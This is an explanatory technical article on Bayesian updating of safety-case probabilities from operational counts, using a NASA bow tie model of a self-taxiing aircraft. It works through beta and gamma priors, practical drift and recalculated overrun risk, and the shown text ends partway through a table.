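# Updating the probabilities in a safety case from operational counts, and recalculating system risk

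## What is a safety case, and which of its numbers can operation test?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In the United Kingdom, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one to be approved, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020). Aviation regulators also ask for safety cases, especially for technology that existing rules don't adequately cover. *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures* (Denney, Pai and Whiteside) describes one that led the US Federal Aviation Administration to allow a NASA trial in which several small drones flew beyond their pilots' sight over sparsely populated land.

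Safety cases often include probabilities that describe how often something goes wrong, how often a protective measure then works, and how likely an accident remains after that. Engineers set these figures before the system enters service, using tests, analysis and judgement. Once the system is running, people can count what happens and update the figures with Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability estimate in light of new data. A model of the system's hazards and protections then turns the updated figures into a new estimate of accident risk. Operators can check some of the numbers in a safety case within weeks and others only after years, and a few are decisions that no count could confirm or refute.

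### Claims, argument and evidence

The argument in a safety case is structured as a tree, with a top claim at the root, for instance that an aircraft can taxi safely without a pilot. Engineers break that claim into narrower ones, explain why they think the narrower ones together suffice, and continue until each claim is small enough for evidence to settle. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the design, the development process, prior experience, testing and formal analysis as possible sources of evidence. A test record, for example, might support the claim that a backup takes over when the main system fails. The argument is the reasoning that connects that record to the top claim.

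Claims near the bottom of the tree may fail fairly often without serious harm, because other safety mechanisms and margins keep a local fault from becoming an accident. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) make this point about automated driving in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. It applies to any attempt to learn from counts, because most of the data are about claims low in the tree rather than the top claim, which is the one people care about.

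### An aircraft that taxis itself

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network with roughly 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters estimates two errors from video taken by a camera on the wing. The cross-track error is the sideways distance between the nose wheel and the runway centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. A conventional controller converts both estimates into steering commands. The aircraft should stay within two metres of the centreline, a limit that suits this application and type of aircraft.

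Crossing the two-metre limit does no damage in itself, but running off the side of the pavement may. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, built a risk model around these two events for a single operating context, taxiing at 25 knots (about 46 kilometres an hour) on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and without crosswind. Their 2024 paper, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, presents the model as a bow tie diagram, with causes on the left, loss of control over a hazard in the middle, consequences on the right, and barriers along the paths.

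| Label | Event or barrier | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A controller malfunction steers the aircraft away from the centreline | Initiating event |
| E2 | Centreline markings are obscured or invisible | Initiating event |
| E3 | The aircraft exceeds the allowed offset from the centreline | Top event |
| E4 | The aircraft runs off the side of the runway | Consequence |
| B1 | Runtime monitoring | Prevention barrier |
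| B2 | Controller failover | Prevention barrier |
| B3 | Redundancy | Prevention barrier |
| B4 | Perception failover | Prevention barrier |
| B5 | Emergency braking | Recovery barrier |

A hazard is an activity or condition with the potential for harm, here an aircraft moving under its own guidance on a wet runway in poor light. An initiating event, or threat, starts a path towards that harm. The top event is the loss of control over the hazard, and the consequence is the harmful event that may follow. (Denney and Pai also apply the word "hazard" to E3 itself.)

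A barrier is a safety measure that stops one event from leading to the next. B1 to B4 act before the aircraft exceeds its offset, and B5 acts only afterwards. Each barrier consists of controls, the devices or actions that make it work. In perception failover, the control disengages the neural network once the aircraft has been out of position by more than a set distance or for more than a set time.

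A real system needs many such diagrams, and some of them share events. In the NASA drone trial, one bow tie had loss of safe separation from a manned aircraft as its consequence. Another had that loss as its top event and a mid-air collision as its consequence. Joining the diagrams at their shared events produces a safety architecture, which is a model of how initiating events lead to accidents and which barriers stand between them.

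### Integrity and demands

Barrier integrity is the probability that a barrier does its job on demand, in a stated operating context. A demand is an occasion when the barrier is needed and so can succeed or fail. A month of smooth taxiing along clear markings is therefore no evidence of how well perception failover copes with obscured ones.

Denney and Pai count successful disengagements by subtracting the failed ones from all taxi operations in the context. This is correct only if every operation placed a demand on the barrier. If most did not, the subtraction counts successes that never happened.

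Papers also differ on whether a high integrity value is good or bad. In the drone paper, Denney and colleagues define integrity as the likelihood of a dangerous breach, so a value of 0.01 describes a good barrier, whereas under the 2024 definition it describes one that almost never works.

### Risk levels and the target

Denney and Pai grade the risk of a consequence using a matrix with five categories of probability, from A (frequent) to E (extremely improbable), and five of severity, from 5 (minimal) to 1 (catastrophic). Initial risk is the grade without the barriers, and residual risk is the grade with them. The runway overrun E4 has an initial risk of 4A, which counts as medium, and a residual risk of 4D, which counts as low. The digit stays the same because the barriers in this example reduce the probability of an overrun but not its severity. Each cell of the matrix covers a wide band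 of probabilities, so risk can rise considerably without changing grade. Denney and Pai therefore also compute a risk ratio, which is the current estimated probability of an event divided by its approved baseline or target.

The target level of safety is the highest acceptable probability of a given accident per unit of operation. In the taxiing example, it is one lateral overrun per million taxi operations. Regulations and approval processes usually set this target, which is a choice about how much risk to accept. Operating data can help show whether a system meets the target, but not whether the target is right.

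Splitting the target among operating contexts takes some care. If a tenth of all taxi operations happen in the wet, dim conditions of the example, Denney and Pai reduce the exposure in proportion and allow one overrun per 100,000 operations of that kind. But this uses the whole allowance on a tenth of the traffic, leaving none for the rest. To keep the overall figure at one in a million, an operator would need a stricter limit for those conditions.

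### Measures, metrics and indicators

A measure is something directly observable in the system, its environment or its development, such as the moment when the neural network disengages. A metric is a value that engineers compute from measures or other metrics, such as the number of failed disengagements. A safety indicator, or safety performance indicator, combines a metric with a threshold and an amount of operation over which to judge it. One of Denney and Pai's indicators allows at most two failed disengagements in ten taxi operations in the stated context.

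Safety engineers also sort indicators by when they give warning. Lagging indicators record incidents that have already happened, such as overruns. Leading indicators reveal problems before a serious loss. Failed disengagements are leading indicators because an aircraft can have many of them without leaving the runway.

### What the counts can reach

How quickly operation can test a number depends mostly on how often the event it describes happens. Denney and Pai put the probability of obscured markings at 0.05 per taxi operation. An operator should then meet them about once in 20 operations, and a few hundred would give a usable estimate.

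Barrier integrity takes longer to test, because only demands on a barrier provide evidence about it. If obscured markings trigger perception failover, 1,000 taxi operations supply about 50 demands. Emergency braking takes even longer to test, because it faces a demand only after the prevention barriers along some path have failed. Better prevention barriers therefore leave less operational evidence about emergency braking.

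The accident itself, an overrun, is too rare to measure well by counting. A fleet that made 1,000 taxi operations a day would need nearly three years to reach a million, and a count of zero or one overrun in that time would still leave the true rate quite uncertain. The method therefore uses counts of the common events and failures to calculate the accident rate.

The calculation depends on the diagram, which the counts test only weakly. A cause missing from the diagram has no counter; it comes to light when an aircraft strays from the centreline and no one can trace the deviation to E1 or E2. Severity is also hard to check, because checking it requires accidents. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides for a software certification meeting, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) wrote of such risk models that "the goal is insight, not numbers". That seems a sensible way to read an overrun probability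 calculated to five significant figures.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose engineers have narrowed a barrier's integrity down to two values, nine successes in ten demands or five in ten, and find them equally credible. That even split is the prior, the probability distribution for an unknown quantity before new data come in.

The barrier fails on its first demand in service. The likelihood is the probability of that observation under each possibility, which is one in ten for the better barrier and five in ten for the worse. A failure is five times as probable with the worse barrier, so the odds shift from even to five to one in favour of the barrier being the worse one. The engineers' probability for the better barrier drops from a half to a sixth. This new distribution is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next demand. If the barrier works that time, the probability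 of the better barrier recovers only to a little over a quarter, because the worse barrier also works half the time.

In practice, an integrity can take any value between zero and one, so Denney and Pai use a beta distribution as the prior. Its two parameters act like earlier counts of successes and failures.

### Practical drift and changes in the environment

The 2024 framework addresses practical drift, a gradual departure of operation from the approved design that raises risk, often without visible harm. Suppose an airport wants aircraft to spend less time on its runways. On a large runway in clear, dry weather, staff let the neural network stay engaged a little longer after a deviation, or they widen the permitted offset. Traffic moves faster and nothing bad happens, so the relaxed setting becomes normal and another relaxation follows. The safety margin shrinks while the accident record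 stays clean, although nobody is trying to subvert safety. Denney and Pai compare this to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when that is above the legal limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier.

Counts can expose such drift only if the definition of a failure stays the same. When staff relax the disengagement limit, a disengagement that breaches the original limit must still count as a failure. Denney and Pai say explicitly that the metric should not change along with the practice. Otherwise the data would show a barrier working perfectly even when disengagements breached the original limit.

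Changes in the operating environment come from outside the system. Markings can wear away or the weather can worsen even when everyone follows the approved design exactly. In the model, such a change affects the probability of an initiating event such as E2, whereas looser use of a barrier affects that barrier's integrity. The two can be hard to separate in an operating log. If aircraft start to exceed their offset more often at dusk, the paint may be fading or the disengagement setting may be too loose. Distinguishing these causes requires separate counts of obscured markings and of the barrier's demands and failures.

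### During a mission and between missions

Updating risk from operational data can mean two different things. The first is done while the aircraft is moving. Asaadi and colleagues used a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that follows linked quantities through time, to estimate the aircraft's true position on the runway and forecast it about two seconds ahead. They based that interval on the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the two-metre limit. If the model put the probability of being outside the limit at 30% or more, the claim of safe tracking no longer held. They set this threshold by engineering judgement, as a compromise between avoiding overruns and not stopping too often. The estimates were used to generate commands to stop, slow down or continue. They tested the model in a flight simulator.

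*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a Bayesian network that continually receives evidence, including a measure of how far the current inputs differ from the machine-learning component's training data.

The second activity revises the safety case between missions. Analysts collect counts over many taxi operations, perhaps from a whole fleet, and use them to update the integrities and event probabilities that the case relies on. Asaadi and colleagues say it makes more sense to change the written argument at well-defined points between missions than in the faster loop, because its main purpose is to convince people. The two activities can lead to different conclusions. Every taxi operation in a month may end safely, without the runtime model indicating a problem, while the month's counts show that a barrier failed more often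 than the safety case assumed.

### From dynamic safety cases to the 2024 framework

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli, of the University of York, proposed safety cases that would develop along with the system. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues credit that paper with presenting the idea first, in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). The proposed life cycle included identifying the sources of uncertainty in a case, analysing operational data and updating confidence in the relevant claims. The data would also prompt changes to the argument.

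The idea of attaching indicators to claims gained a wider audience through UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, dates the first draft to March 2019, the first edition to April 2020 and the second to March 2022. The third edition, which added autonomous trucking, followed in March 2023 (*Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed that edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

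Aviation used safety performance indicators long before UL 4600, which made them a condition on the safety case itself. Under the standard, as Ratiu and colleagues explain, each indicator belongs to a claim, and a breach of its threshold means that the claim is false. A claim can still be false while its indicator stays within bounds. The standard also rules out relying on lagging indicators alone.

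A breached indicator therefore shows which part of an argument has failed, but not how much the accident risk has changed. In 2024, Denney and Pai set out to estimate that change by attaching indicators to the events and barriers of the safety architecture as well as to the claims of the argument. The risk model can then use a revised barrier integrity to recalculate the probability of an overrun. This also helps when practical drift has made a claim false, yet performance has improved and no one has been harmed. The argument alone would show only that the claim is false, whereas the risk model estimates how much the drift has reduced safety.

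Herd and colleagues instead track confidence in individual claims. Their updating rule is deliberately not Bayesian. Confidence grows slowly while an indicator holds and drops immediately when a violation occurs. They regard their method and the 2024 framework as complementary, since the latter estimates the risk of the accident.

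## How do counted successes and failures revise one probability?

To update a barrier's probability of success with Bayes' rule, engineers add the successes and failures from operation to those from testing, then divide the total successes by the total number of trials. The algebra behind this shows what must be true for the addition to make sense.

### From test counts to a posterior

Let p be the unknown integrity of a barrier that succeeded s times and failed f times in t tests. Denney and Pai turn those counts into a prior, Beta(s, f), whose density at each value of p is proportional to

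pˢ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᶠ⁻¹

In operation, the barrier then faces n demands, succeeding on y and failing on x. For a given p, each success has probability p and each failure has probability 1 − p, so any particular sequence of y successes and x failures has probability pʸ(1 − p)ˣ. The binomial formula also multiplies this by the number of possible orders of the results. That number is the same for every p, so it does not affect the relative likelihoods of different values of p.

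The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

pˢ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᶠ⁻¹ × pʸ (1 − p)ˣ = pˢ⁺ʸ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᶠ⁺ˣ⁻¹

The right-hand side has the form of another beta distribution, Beta(s + y, f + x). Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family. Denney and Pai give computational convenience as one reason for choosing a conjugate prior.

The mean of the prior is s/t, the success rate in testing, and the mean of the posterior is (s + y)/(t + n). The variance of the prior, sf/(t²(t + 1)), measures how uncertain the estimate is. The same formula with the combined counts gives the variance of the posterior.

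The posterior depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, so an analyst can update after every demand or once a month and reach the same result. The drawback is that four failures in a row last week have the same effect as four scattered over a year, although the first pattern is more worrying.

### The perception failover barrier

Denney and Pai give an example for perception failover (B4) in which 8 of 32 hypothetical flight tests in the wet, dim context fail. The prior is Beta(24, 8), which has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.0057, or a standard deviation of about 0.075.

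After deployment, the operator relaxes the disengagement setting. In ten taxi operations, six disengagements meet the original limit and four fail it. Adding these counts to the Beta(24, 8) prior gives a posterior of Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4), or Beta(30, 12). Its mean is 30/42, or 0.714, and its variance is 0.0047.

So the barrier's estimated integrity falls by less than four percentage points, even though it worked in only six of the ten new trials. The distribution also gets slightly narrower, because it is now based on 42 trials instead of 32. Herd and Heinemann, whose own rule imposes an immediate penalty for a violation, point out that adding counts typically increases confidence. This is correct if the probability is fixed, because every trial then gives information about the same value, but it is less reassuring when the failures are the first sign that the barrier has changed.

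### How the size of the prior sets the speed of change

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the success rate in testing and the success rate in operation. Testing gets the weight t/(t + n) and operation gets n/(t + n). For B4 the weights are 32/42 and 10/42, so the estimate stays much closer to the testing rate of 0.75 than to the operational rate of 0.6.

The table shows three priors with the same mean but different sizes, each updated with operating data in which the barrier fails 40% of the time.

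| Prior | Mean before operation | After 4 failures in 10 demands | After 40 failures in 100 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.643 | 0.606 |
| Beta(24, 8) | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| Beta(240, 80) | 0.75 | 0.745 | 0.714 |

The estimate is halfway to the operating rate once there have been as many demands in operation as there were tests. It is nine-tenths of the way there after nine times as many demands as tests, or 288 for B4.

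When the test record is large, new results hardly change the estimate. In Herd and Heinemann's example, a traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106. With a flat prior, those counts give a posterior mean of 0.956. Ten further misses in a row would lower it only to 0.952. Such a run would alarm an engineer, so an operator who needs a quick warning can't rely on the posterior mean.

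Scarce data cause the opposite problem, because the estimate then depends more on the prior. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimated how reliably an object detector finds people in driving images. They gave the prior the weight of two observations and varied its mean from 0.1 to 0.9. This moved the estimate from 0.6499 to 0.6503 with 4,242 observations from clear daytime scenes, but from 0.217 to 0.283 with 22 observations from fog at dawn or dusk.

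The weight given to the tests is partly a judgement about their relevance. Denney and Pai count one flight test as one taxi operation. An engineer who counted each test as half an operation would start from Beta(12, 4) and end at 0.692 instead of 0.714. Herd and Heinemann similarly add uncertainty to the cone detector's test result because they don't fully know the quality of the test data. In beta terms, this is like counting fewer tests.

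### A test campaign without failures

Raw test counts can't serve as the prior's parameters when the tests produce no failures, because both parameters of a beta distribution must be greater than zero. Beta(32, 0) is therefore not a valid prior, and the beta formulas would give it a mean of one and a variance of zero, as though 32 successful tests had proved that the barrier could never fail.

The usual remedy is to start with a weak prior and add the test counts. Herd and Heinemann use Beta(1, 1), which is flat and treats every integrity value as equally credible. After 32 successes and no failures, it becomes Beta(33, 1), with a mean of 0.971. In *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, slides for a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission course, Kelly and Smith (2009) use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), when they want the data to dominate. With the same counts, it would give a mean of 0.985.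 The corresponding failure probabilities are 2.9% and 1.5%, which differ by almost a factor of two. More cautious priors exist for cases where the result depends this much on the prior.

The same remedy helps when there is almost no evidence. In the test images that Herd and colleagues used, a truck appeared in fog at night only once, and the detector missed it. The raw success rate is zero, but a flat prior gives an estimated success rate of one third, with a very wide distribution around it.

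For B4 the choice matters little. A flat start would turn the published 0.714 into 31/44, or 0.705.

### Events counted by the hour or the mile

A controller may malfunction at any moment while it is running, and may do so twice in one taxi operation, so its malfunctions don't come from separate trials. For such events, engineers estimate a rate λ per hour, mile or year, and use the gamma distribution instead of the beta.

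If events occur independently at a constant rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of k events in an exposure T as (λT)ᵏ exp(−λT)/k!. A gamma prior with parameters a and b has a density proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bλ). Multiplying the two and dropping everything that doesn't depend on λ leaves

λᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ exp(−(b + T)λ)

The posterior is another gamma distribution, with parameters a + k and b + T. The first parameter acts like a count of earlier events, and the second like the exposure in which they occurred. The posterior mean is (a + k)/(b + T), and the variance is (a + k)/(b + T)².

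Kelly and Smith apply this to a nuclear plant losing its outside electricity supply. Their prior, drawn from industry data, is a gamma distribution with parameters 1.58 and 43.96 years, and a mean of 0.036 losses a year. After the plant has one loss in 9.2 years of operation, the parameters become 2.58 and 53.16 years, and the mean rises to 0.049 a year, or about one loss in 20 years. An estimate from the plant's own record alone would be about one loss in nine years. There is a 90% probability that the true rate lies between 0.011 and 0.11 a year, a tenfold range that is about as narrow as can be expected from one event.

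Denney and Pai mention that exposure could be measured in flight hours instead of taxi operations, using the average length of an operation to convert between them. The conversion is harmless for an event whose chance grows with time, but would be misleading for one that depends on something else, such as the number of runway intersections an aircraft crosses.

### Independent trials, a constant probability and representative tests

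Adding counts is valid only if the trials are independent, the probability stays constant, and the tests are representative of operation. Denney and Pai call the binomial distribution a reasonable initial model. They say analysts should recheck its preconditions as data accumulate, and may need other distributions and numerical methods.

Trials are not independent when they share a cause. If ten aircraft taxi along the same worn stretch of paint on one evening, the ten results are closer to one observation than to ten. Counting them as ten makes the posterior too narrow and lets one bad evening move it too far. Video makes the problem worse because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. Herd and Heinemann count violations in separate windows of ten frames and assume the windows are independent, but they list the correlation between windows as future work.

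It is just as easy to assume wrongly that a probability is constant. One of Kelly and Smith's examples uses nine years of valve leakage data, with 52 demands a year. The valves failed 21 times in the first seven years and 15 times in the last two. Pooling all nine years gives a failure probability of 7.7%, whereas the last two years alone give 14.4%. Probabilities can also vary with circumstances. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) expects an autonomous vehicle's chance of catastrophic failure per mile to change with road conditions. Herd and colleagues consider a single failure probability rarely adequate for machine-learning components.

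Denney and Pai rely on the original safety case to show that tests represent operation, but the B4 example casts doubt on that assumption. The 32 flight tests examined a barrier with the original disengagement setting, while the ten taxi operations used a looser one. The posterior mean of 0.714 therefore combines two configurations and is not a good estimate for either. An engineer estimating how the relaxed barrier performs would give the old tests much less weight and get an answer nearer 0.6, with much more uncertainty.

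Kelly and Smith describe a check that can expose some of these problems. Before updating, the analyst calculates how probable the new data would be if the prior were right. Their example is the probability that an emergency diesel generator fails to start, with a Beta(0.957, 190) prior built from the record of US commercial reactors. Because this prior describes failure, its first parameter counts failures. Under the prior, three or more failures in 24 demands would have a probability of about 0.001. Even after the update, three failures in 24 remain quite unlikely. Kelly and Smith suggest that the industry prior may not describe this generator, and they ask whether its failures are independent.

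B4 passes the same check easily. Under Beta(24, 8), the chance of four or more failures in ten demands is about one in four.

### The simpler rule of 2023

A year before the framework appeared, Denney and colleagues presented a counting rule that uses no distributions. They treated the probability p of an event as an expected upper bound, equivalent to m occurrences in N missions. Over the next k missions, the expected number of occurrences is kp. If the observed number is no higher than kp, rounded to the nearest integer, p stays the same. If it is higher, the new probability is m plus the observed number, divided by N + k. The slide uses one letter for both the expected and the observed number, but the formula must mean the observed number, because using the expected number would never change p. The same rule applies to barriers.

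When the rule calls for an update, the result equals the mean of the beta posterior. B4 had 8 failures in 32 tests, so 2.5 failures would be expected in ten operations. The four observed exceed that whichever way it is rounded. The failure probability becomes (8 + 4)/(32 + 10) = 12/42 and the integrity 0.714, as in the 2024 paper.

The two methods differ when operation goes well. For E2, obscured centreline markings, Denney and Pai's prior is Beta(10, 190), with a mean of 0.05. If markings are obscured only once in the next 100 operations, the beta posterior's mean drops to 11/300, or 0.037. Under the 2023 rule, the probability stays at 0.05. That is defensible for an upper bound, because one period with few occurrences is a poor reason to lower it.

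Over a longer period, though, the rule can make a steady probability appear to rise. Suppose successive batches of 100 operations contain 3, 7, 3, 7, 3 and 7 cases of obscured markings, which is 5% overall. The beta posterior's mean ends at 40/800, or 0.05, where it began. Under the 2023 rule, if analysts leave the batches that call for no update out of the record, only the batches with 7 cases count, and the estimate climbs from 0.05 to 0.057, 0.060 and then 0.062. An operator checking for drift would wrongly conclude that obscured markings had become more common. The rule also gives no variance, so nobody can tell an estimate based on 20 missions from one based on 20,000.

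### What counts as a trial

Both methods require the number of trials. For a barrier, a trial is a demand, and Denney and Pai's published arithmetic for barriers is inconsistent.

To update B4, they count the ten taxi operations as ten demands and subtract the four failures, which leaves six successes. To update E2, they reason that the markings must have been obscured four times, since B4 was needed and failed four times. They add four occurrences and six non-occurrences to Beta(10, 190), which gives Beta(14, 196), with a mean of 0.067.

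These two updates can't both be right. If obscured markings are what trigger perception failover, and they occurred four times, then the barrier had four demands and failed on all of them. If it had ten demands and succeeded on six, the markings were obscured ten times. Four is the number of failures, so it is only the minimum number of demands.

| Reading of the ten operations | Posterior for B4 | Mean integrity | Posterior for E2 | Mean probability |
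|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Beta(30, 12) | 0.714 | Beta(14, 196) | 0.067 |
| Four demands, all failed | Beta(24, 12) | 0.667 | Beta(14, 196) | 0.067 |
| Ten demands, four failed | Beta(30, 12) | 0.714 | Beta(20, 190) | 0.095 |

The published pair combines the more favourable figure from each of the two consistent readings, so it gives a lower probability of an overrun than either reading would.

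The published figures would be consistent if something other than obscured markings could also trigger the failover, such as the network drifting off a visible line, but Denney and Pai's inference would then no longer work. Six such triggers, all handled successfully, plus four cases of obscured markings would make ten demands. But Denney and Pai infer the four cases of E2 from the failures of B4, which is valid only if B4 has no other triggers.

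The check that Kelly and Smith apply to the diesel generator is also useful here. Under Beta(10, 190), the chance of obscured markings in four or more of ten operations is only about 0.0016. The numbers here are illustrative, but with real data, an analyst who gets a result like this should go back to the log before updating. The markings might be worse in this context than the prior implied, the same faded stretch might account for all four cases, or some of the demands might have had another cause.

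The miscount has little effect over ten operations, but the error grows with the length of the record. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 taxi operations in the wet, dim context, with obscured markings in 50 of them, and perception failover fails on 20 of those 50. Counting demands gives 30 successes and updates Beta(24, 8) to Beta(54, 28), with a mean integrity of 0.659. Subtracting failures from operations gives 980 successes and Beta(1004, 28), with a mean of 0.973. A barrier that fails on two in five demands would then appear nearly perfect, and more operations along clear markings would raise the estimate further.

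When nobody recorded the number of demands, Kelly and Smith treat it as another unknown and give it its own probability distribution. In their example, a motor-operated valve failed once in somewhere between 12 and 40 demands. They treated every number in that range as about equally probable, and the result was close to what they would have got by assuming 26 demands, the middle of the range. The number of demands had some effect on the estimated failure probability but little on the uncertainty around it.

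The same approach applies to B4 if obscured markings are its only trigger. The number of demands is then between four and ten, and the priors for E2 and B4 together determine the probability of each number. The probability is about 75% for four demands and about 22% for five. The mean integrity is 0.67, very close to the value obtained by assuming that the barrier failed every time. However, this result depends heavily on the prior for E2, which the data have already cast doubt on.

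To avoid guesswork, a log would record for each taxi operation whether the markings were obscured, whether the aircraft met the condition for disengagement and why, and whether the network disengaged within the original limit. The second item is the hardest to record correctly. If the failover system misses a deviation, its own log will contain neither a demand nor a failure, so the count of demands has to come from a separate measurement of the aircraft's position.

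## How does a revised probability change the calculated risk of an accident?

The effect of a revised barrier integrity on the calculated risk depends on where the barrier is in the bow tie. A barrier on a path that rarely leads to an overrun can get much worse without adding much to the overall risk. Emergency braking is at the end of every path, so any change in its integrity affects the risk from every path. Analysts calculate the size of the effect by putting the revised probabilities into a formula that follows the diagram from left to right.

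### From an initiating event to an overrun

Obscured markings lead to an overrun only if every prevention barrier on that path fails and emergency braking then fails too. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of this sequence is the probability of obscured markings multiplied by the probability of each barrier failing in turn, given that the markings are obscured and all earlier barriers have failed.

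In *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS*, Denney, Pai and Johnson simplify this product by assuming that barriers fail independently of each other and of the events they respond to. Each later factor is then the barrier's unconditional failure probability, which is one minus its integrity.

In the taxiing example, let e₁ and e₂ be the probabilities of a controller malfunction (E1) and of obscured markings (E2). Let q₄ and q₅ be the failure probabilities of perception failover (B4) and emergency braking (B5). Finally, let r₁ be the probability that all the prevention barriers on E1's path fail, and r₂ the probability that all those on E2's path other than B4 fail. The two paths reach the top event, an exceeded offset (E3), with probabilities

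a = e₁r₁ and b = e₂q₄r₂

Adding a and b would count twice any operation in which both paths run to the end. Inclusion-exclusion, the rule for the probability that at least one of several events happens, subtracts this overlap:

Pr(E3) = a + b − ab

Pr(E4) = (a + b − ab) × q₅

The overlap equals ab only if the initiating events are independent and the paths have no barrier in common. If the paths share a barrier, the overlap includes its failure probability once instead of twice. With many independent paths, the risk is easier to calculate by multiplying the probabilities that each path does not lead to an accident and subtracting the product from 1.

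The same rule combines several bow ties that lead to the same event. In the NASA drone trial, an intrusion by a manned aircraft was the top event of two diagrams, one for drones flying out of their pilots' sight and one for aircraft in a nearby traffic pattern. Denney and colleagues warn that calculating the risk from only one diagram would understate it. The two diagrams also shared a threat, poor situational awareness among the drone crew, so their paths were not independent.

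Denney and Pai refer readers to *The Role of Safety Architectures in Aviation Safety Cases*, a 2019 journal article they wrote with Iain Whiteside, for the full model behind the 2024 framework. The simpler formulas above closely reproduce their taxiing results.

### Barriers with bow ties of their own

A barrier can have its own bow tie, with the barrier's failure as the top event. The threats in this lower diagram are escalation factors, which are weaknesses or conditions that can defeat the barrier, and further barriers guard against them. The same calculation as in the upper diagram gives the barrier's failure probability, which is then used in the upper diagram.

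Suppose perception failover can fail in two ways. In 20% of demands, glare prevents the main detector from seeing the deviation, and a backup detector misses half of those cases. In 17% of demands, the command to disengage arrives too late, and there is no backup. If the two problems are independent, the barrier's failure probability is 0.10 + 0.17 − 0.017, or 0.253, close to the 0.25 in the flight tests. Eliminating the late commands would reduce it to 0.10, while eliminating the glare would reduce it only to 0.17, so fixing the late commands would help more.

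The lower diagram can also be checked against operational counts. If it predicts that the barrier fails in 5% of demands but operators count failures in 25%, the diagram probably lacks a cause. Denney and Pai propose safety indicators for these lower layers too, so that they can be tested separately against counts.

### The published rise in overrun risk

Denney and Pai start with a probability of 0.05 for both E1 and E2 and calculate an overrun probability of 1.5998 × 10⁻⁵ per taxi operation, or about one in 62,500. The operator then relaxes perception failover. With posterior means of 0.0667 for E2 and 0.7143 for B4, the overrun probability rises to 2.386 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 41,900. The risk ratio is 2.386/1.5998, or 1.49. The risk grade remains 4D, so Denney and Pai suggest that the change to B4 may be acceptably safe, but they add that the ratio indicates increasing risk.

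Because occurrences of E2 are inferred from B4's failures, B4 must lie on E2's path only. The rise in E2 multiplies the probability of that path by 0.0667/0.05, or 1.33. The fall in B4's integrity raises its failure probability from 0.25 to 0.286, which multiplies the path's probability by a further 1.14, for a combined factor of 1.52. The overall risk ratio is slightly lower, at 1.49, because E1's path has not changed. This implies that E2's path carried about 94% of the original risk.

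Most of the rise comes from obscured markings. Updating only E2 gives a ratio of 1.31, and updating only B4 gives 1.13. Denney and Pai attribute the combined ratio of 1.49 to the change in B4, but an operator who restored the original disengagement setting would remove only the smaller part of the rise, because the larger part depends on paint and weather.

B4's contribution would be larger if only the ten operations under the relaxed setting were counted. Its integrity would be 0.6, its failure probability would rise by a factor of 1.6, and the overall ratio would be 2.06.

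Denney and Pai then suppose that the operator also permits larger deviations from the centreline and applies emergency braking later. The integrity of B5 falls to about 0.96, and the overrun probability rises to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the previous figure and 15 times the original. They point out that the risk now exceeds the target even if no one has observed an overrun.

For the result to rise tenfold, B5's failure probability must have risen tenfold, from about 0.004 to 0.04, which means its integrity fell from about 0.996 to 0.96, a loss of 3.6 percentage points. B4 also lost 3.6 points, but this multiplied the path's probability by only 1.14. The effect depends on the ratio of the new failure probability to the old, so a small drop in the integrity of a very reliable barrier can raise the calculated risk far more than the same drop in a less reliable one.

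The following values, worked back from the published results, reproduce all three overrun probabilities to within 1%. They may differ from the integrities that Denney and Pai chose for the individual barriers.

| Quantity | Inferred baseline value |
|---|---|
| All prevention barriers on E1's path fail (r₁) | 0.005 |
| Perception failover fails (q₄) | 0.25 |
| The other prevention barriers on E2's path fail (r₂) | 0.3 |
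| Emergency braking fails (q₅) | 0.004 |
| Path from E1 reaches the top event (a) | 0.00025 |
| Path from E2 reaches the top event (b) | 0.00375 |
| Offset exceeded (E3) | 0.0040 |

The last value is useful because operators can count how often an aircraft exceeds its offset. The model predicts about four such deviations in 1,000 taxi operations at the baseline and about six after the update to E2 and B4. An operator that recorded 20 in 1,000 would have good reason to suspect that the model omits a cause or that barriers fail together, long before anyone could count overruns.

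### How the number of demands changes the ratio

The published update reports ten demands on B4 but only four occurrences of E2. These counts can't both be right if obscured markings are the barrier's only trigger. The table shows the overrun calculation under each of the two consistent readings, using the inferred baseline values.

| Reading of the ten operations | Factor from E2 | Factor from B4 | Overrun probability | Risk ratio |
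|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.33 | 1.14 | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.49 |
| Four demands, all failed | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.73 |
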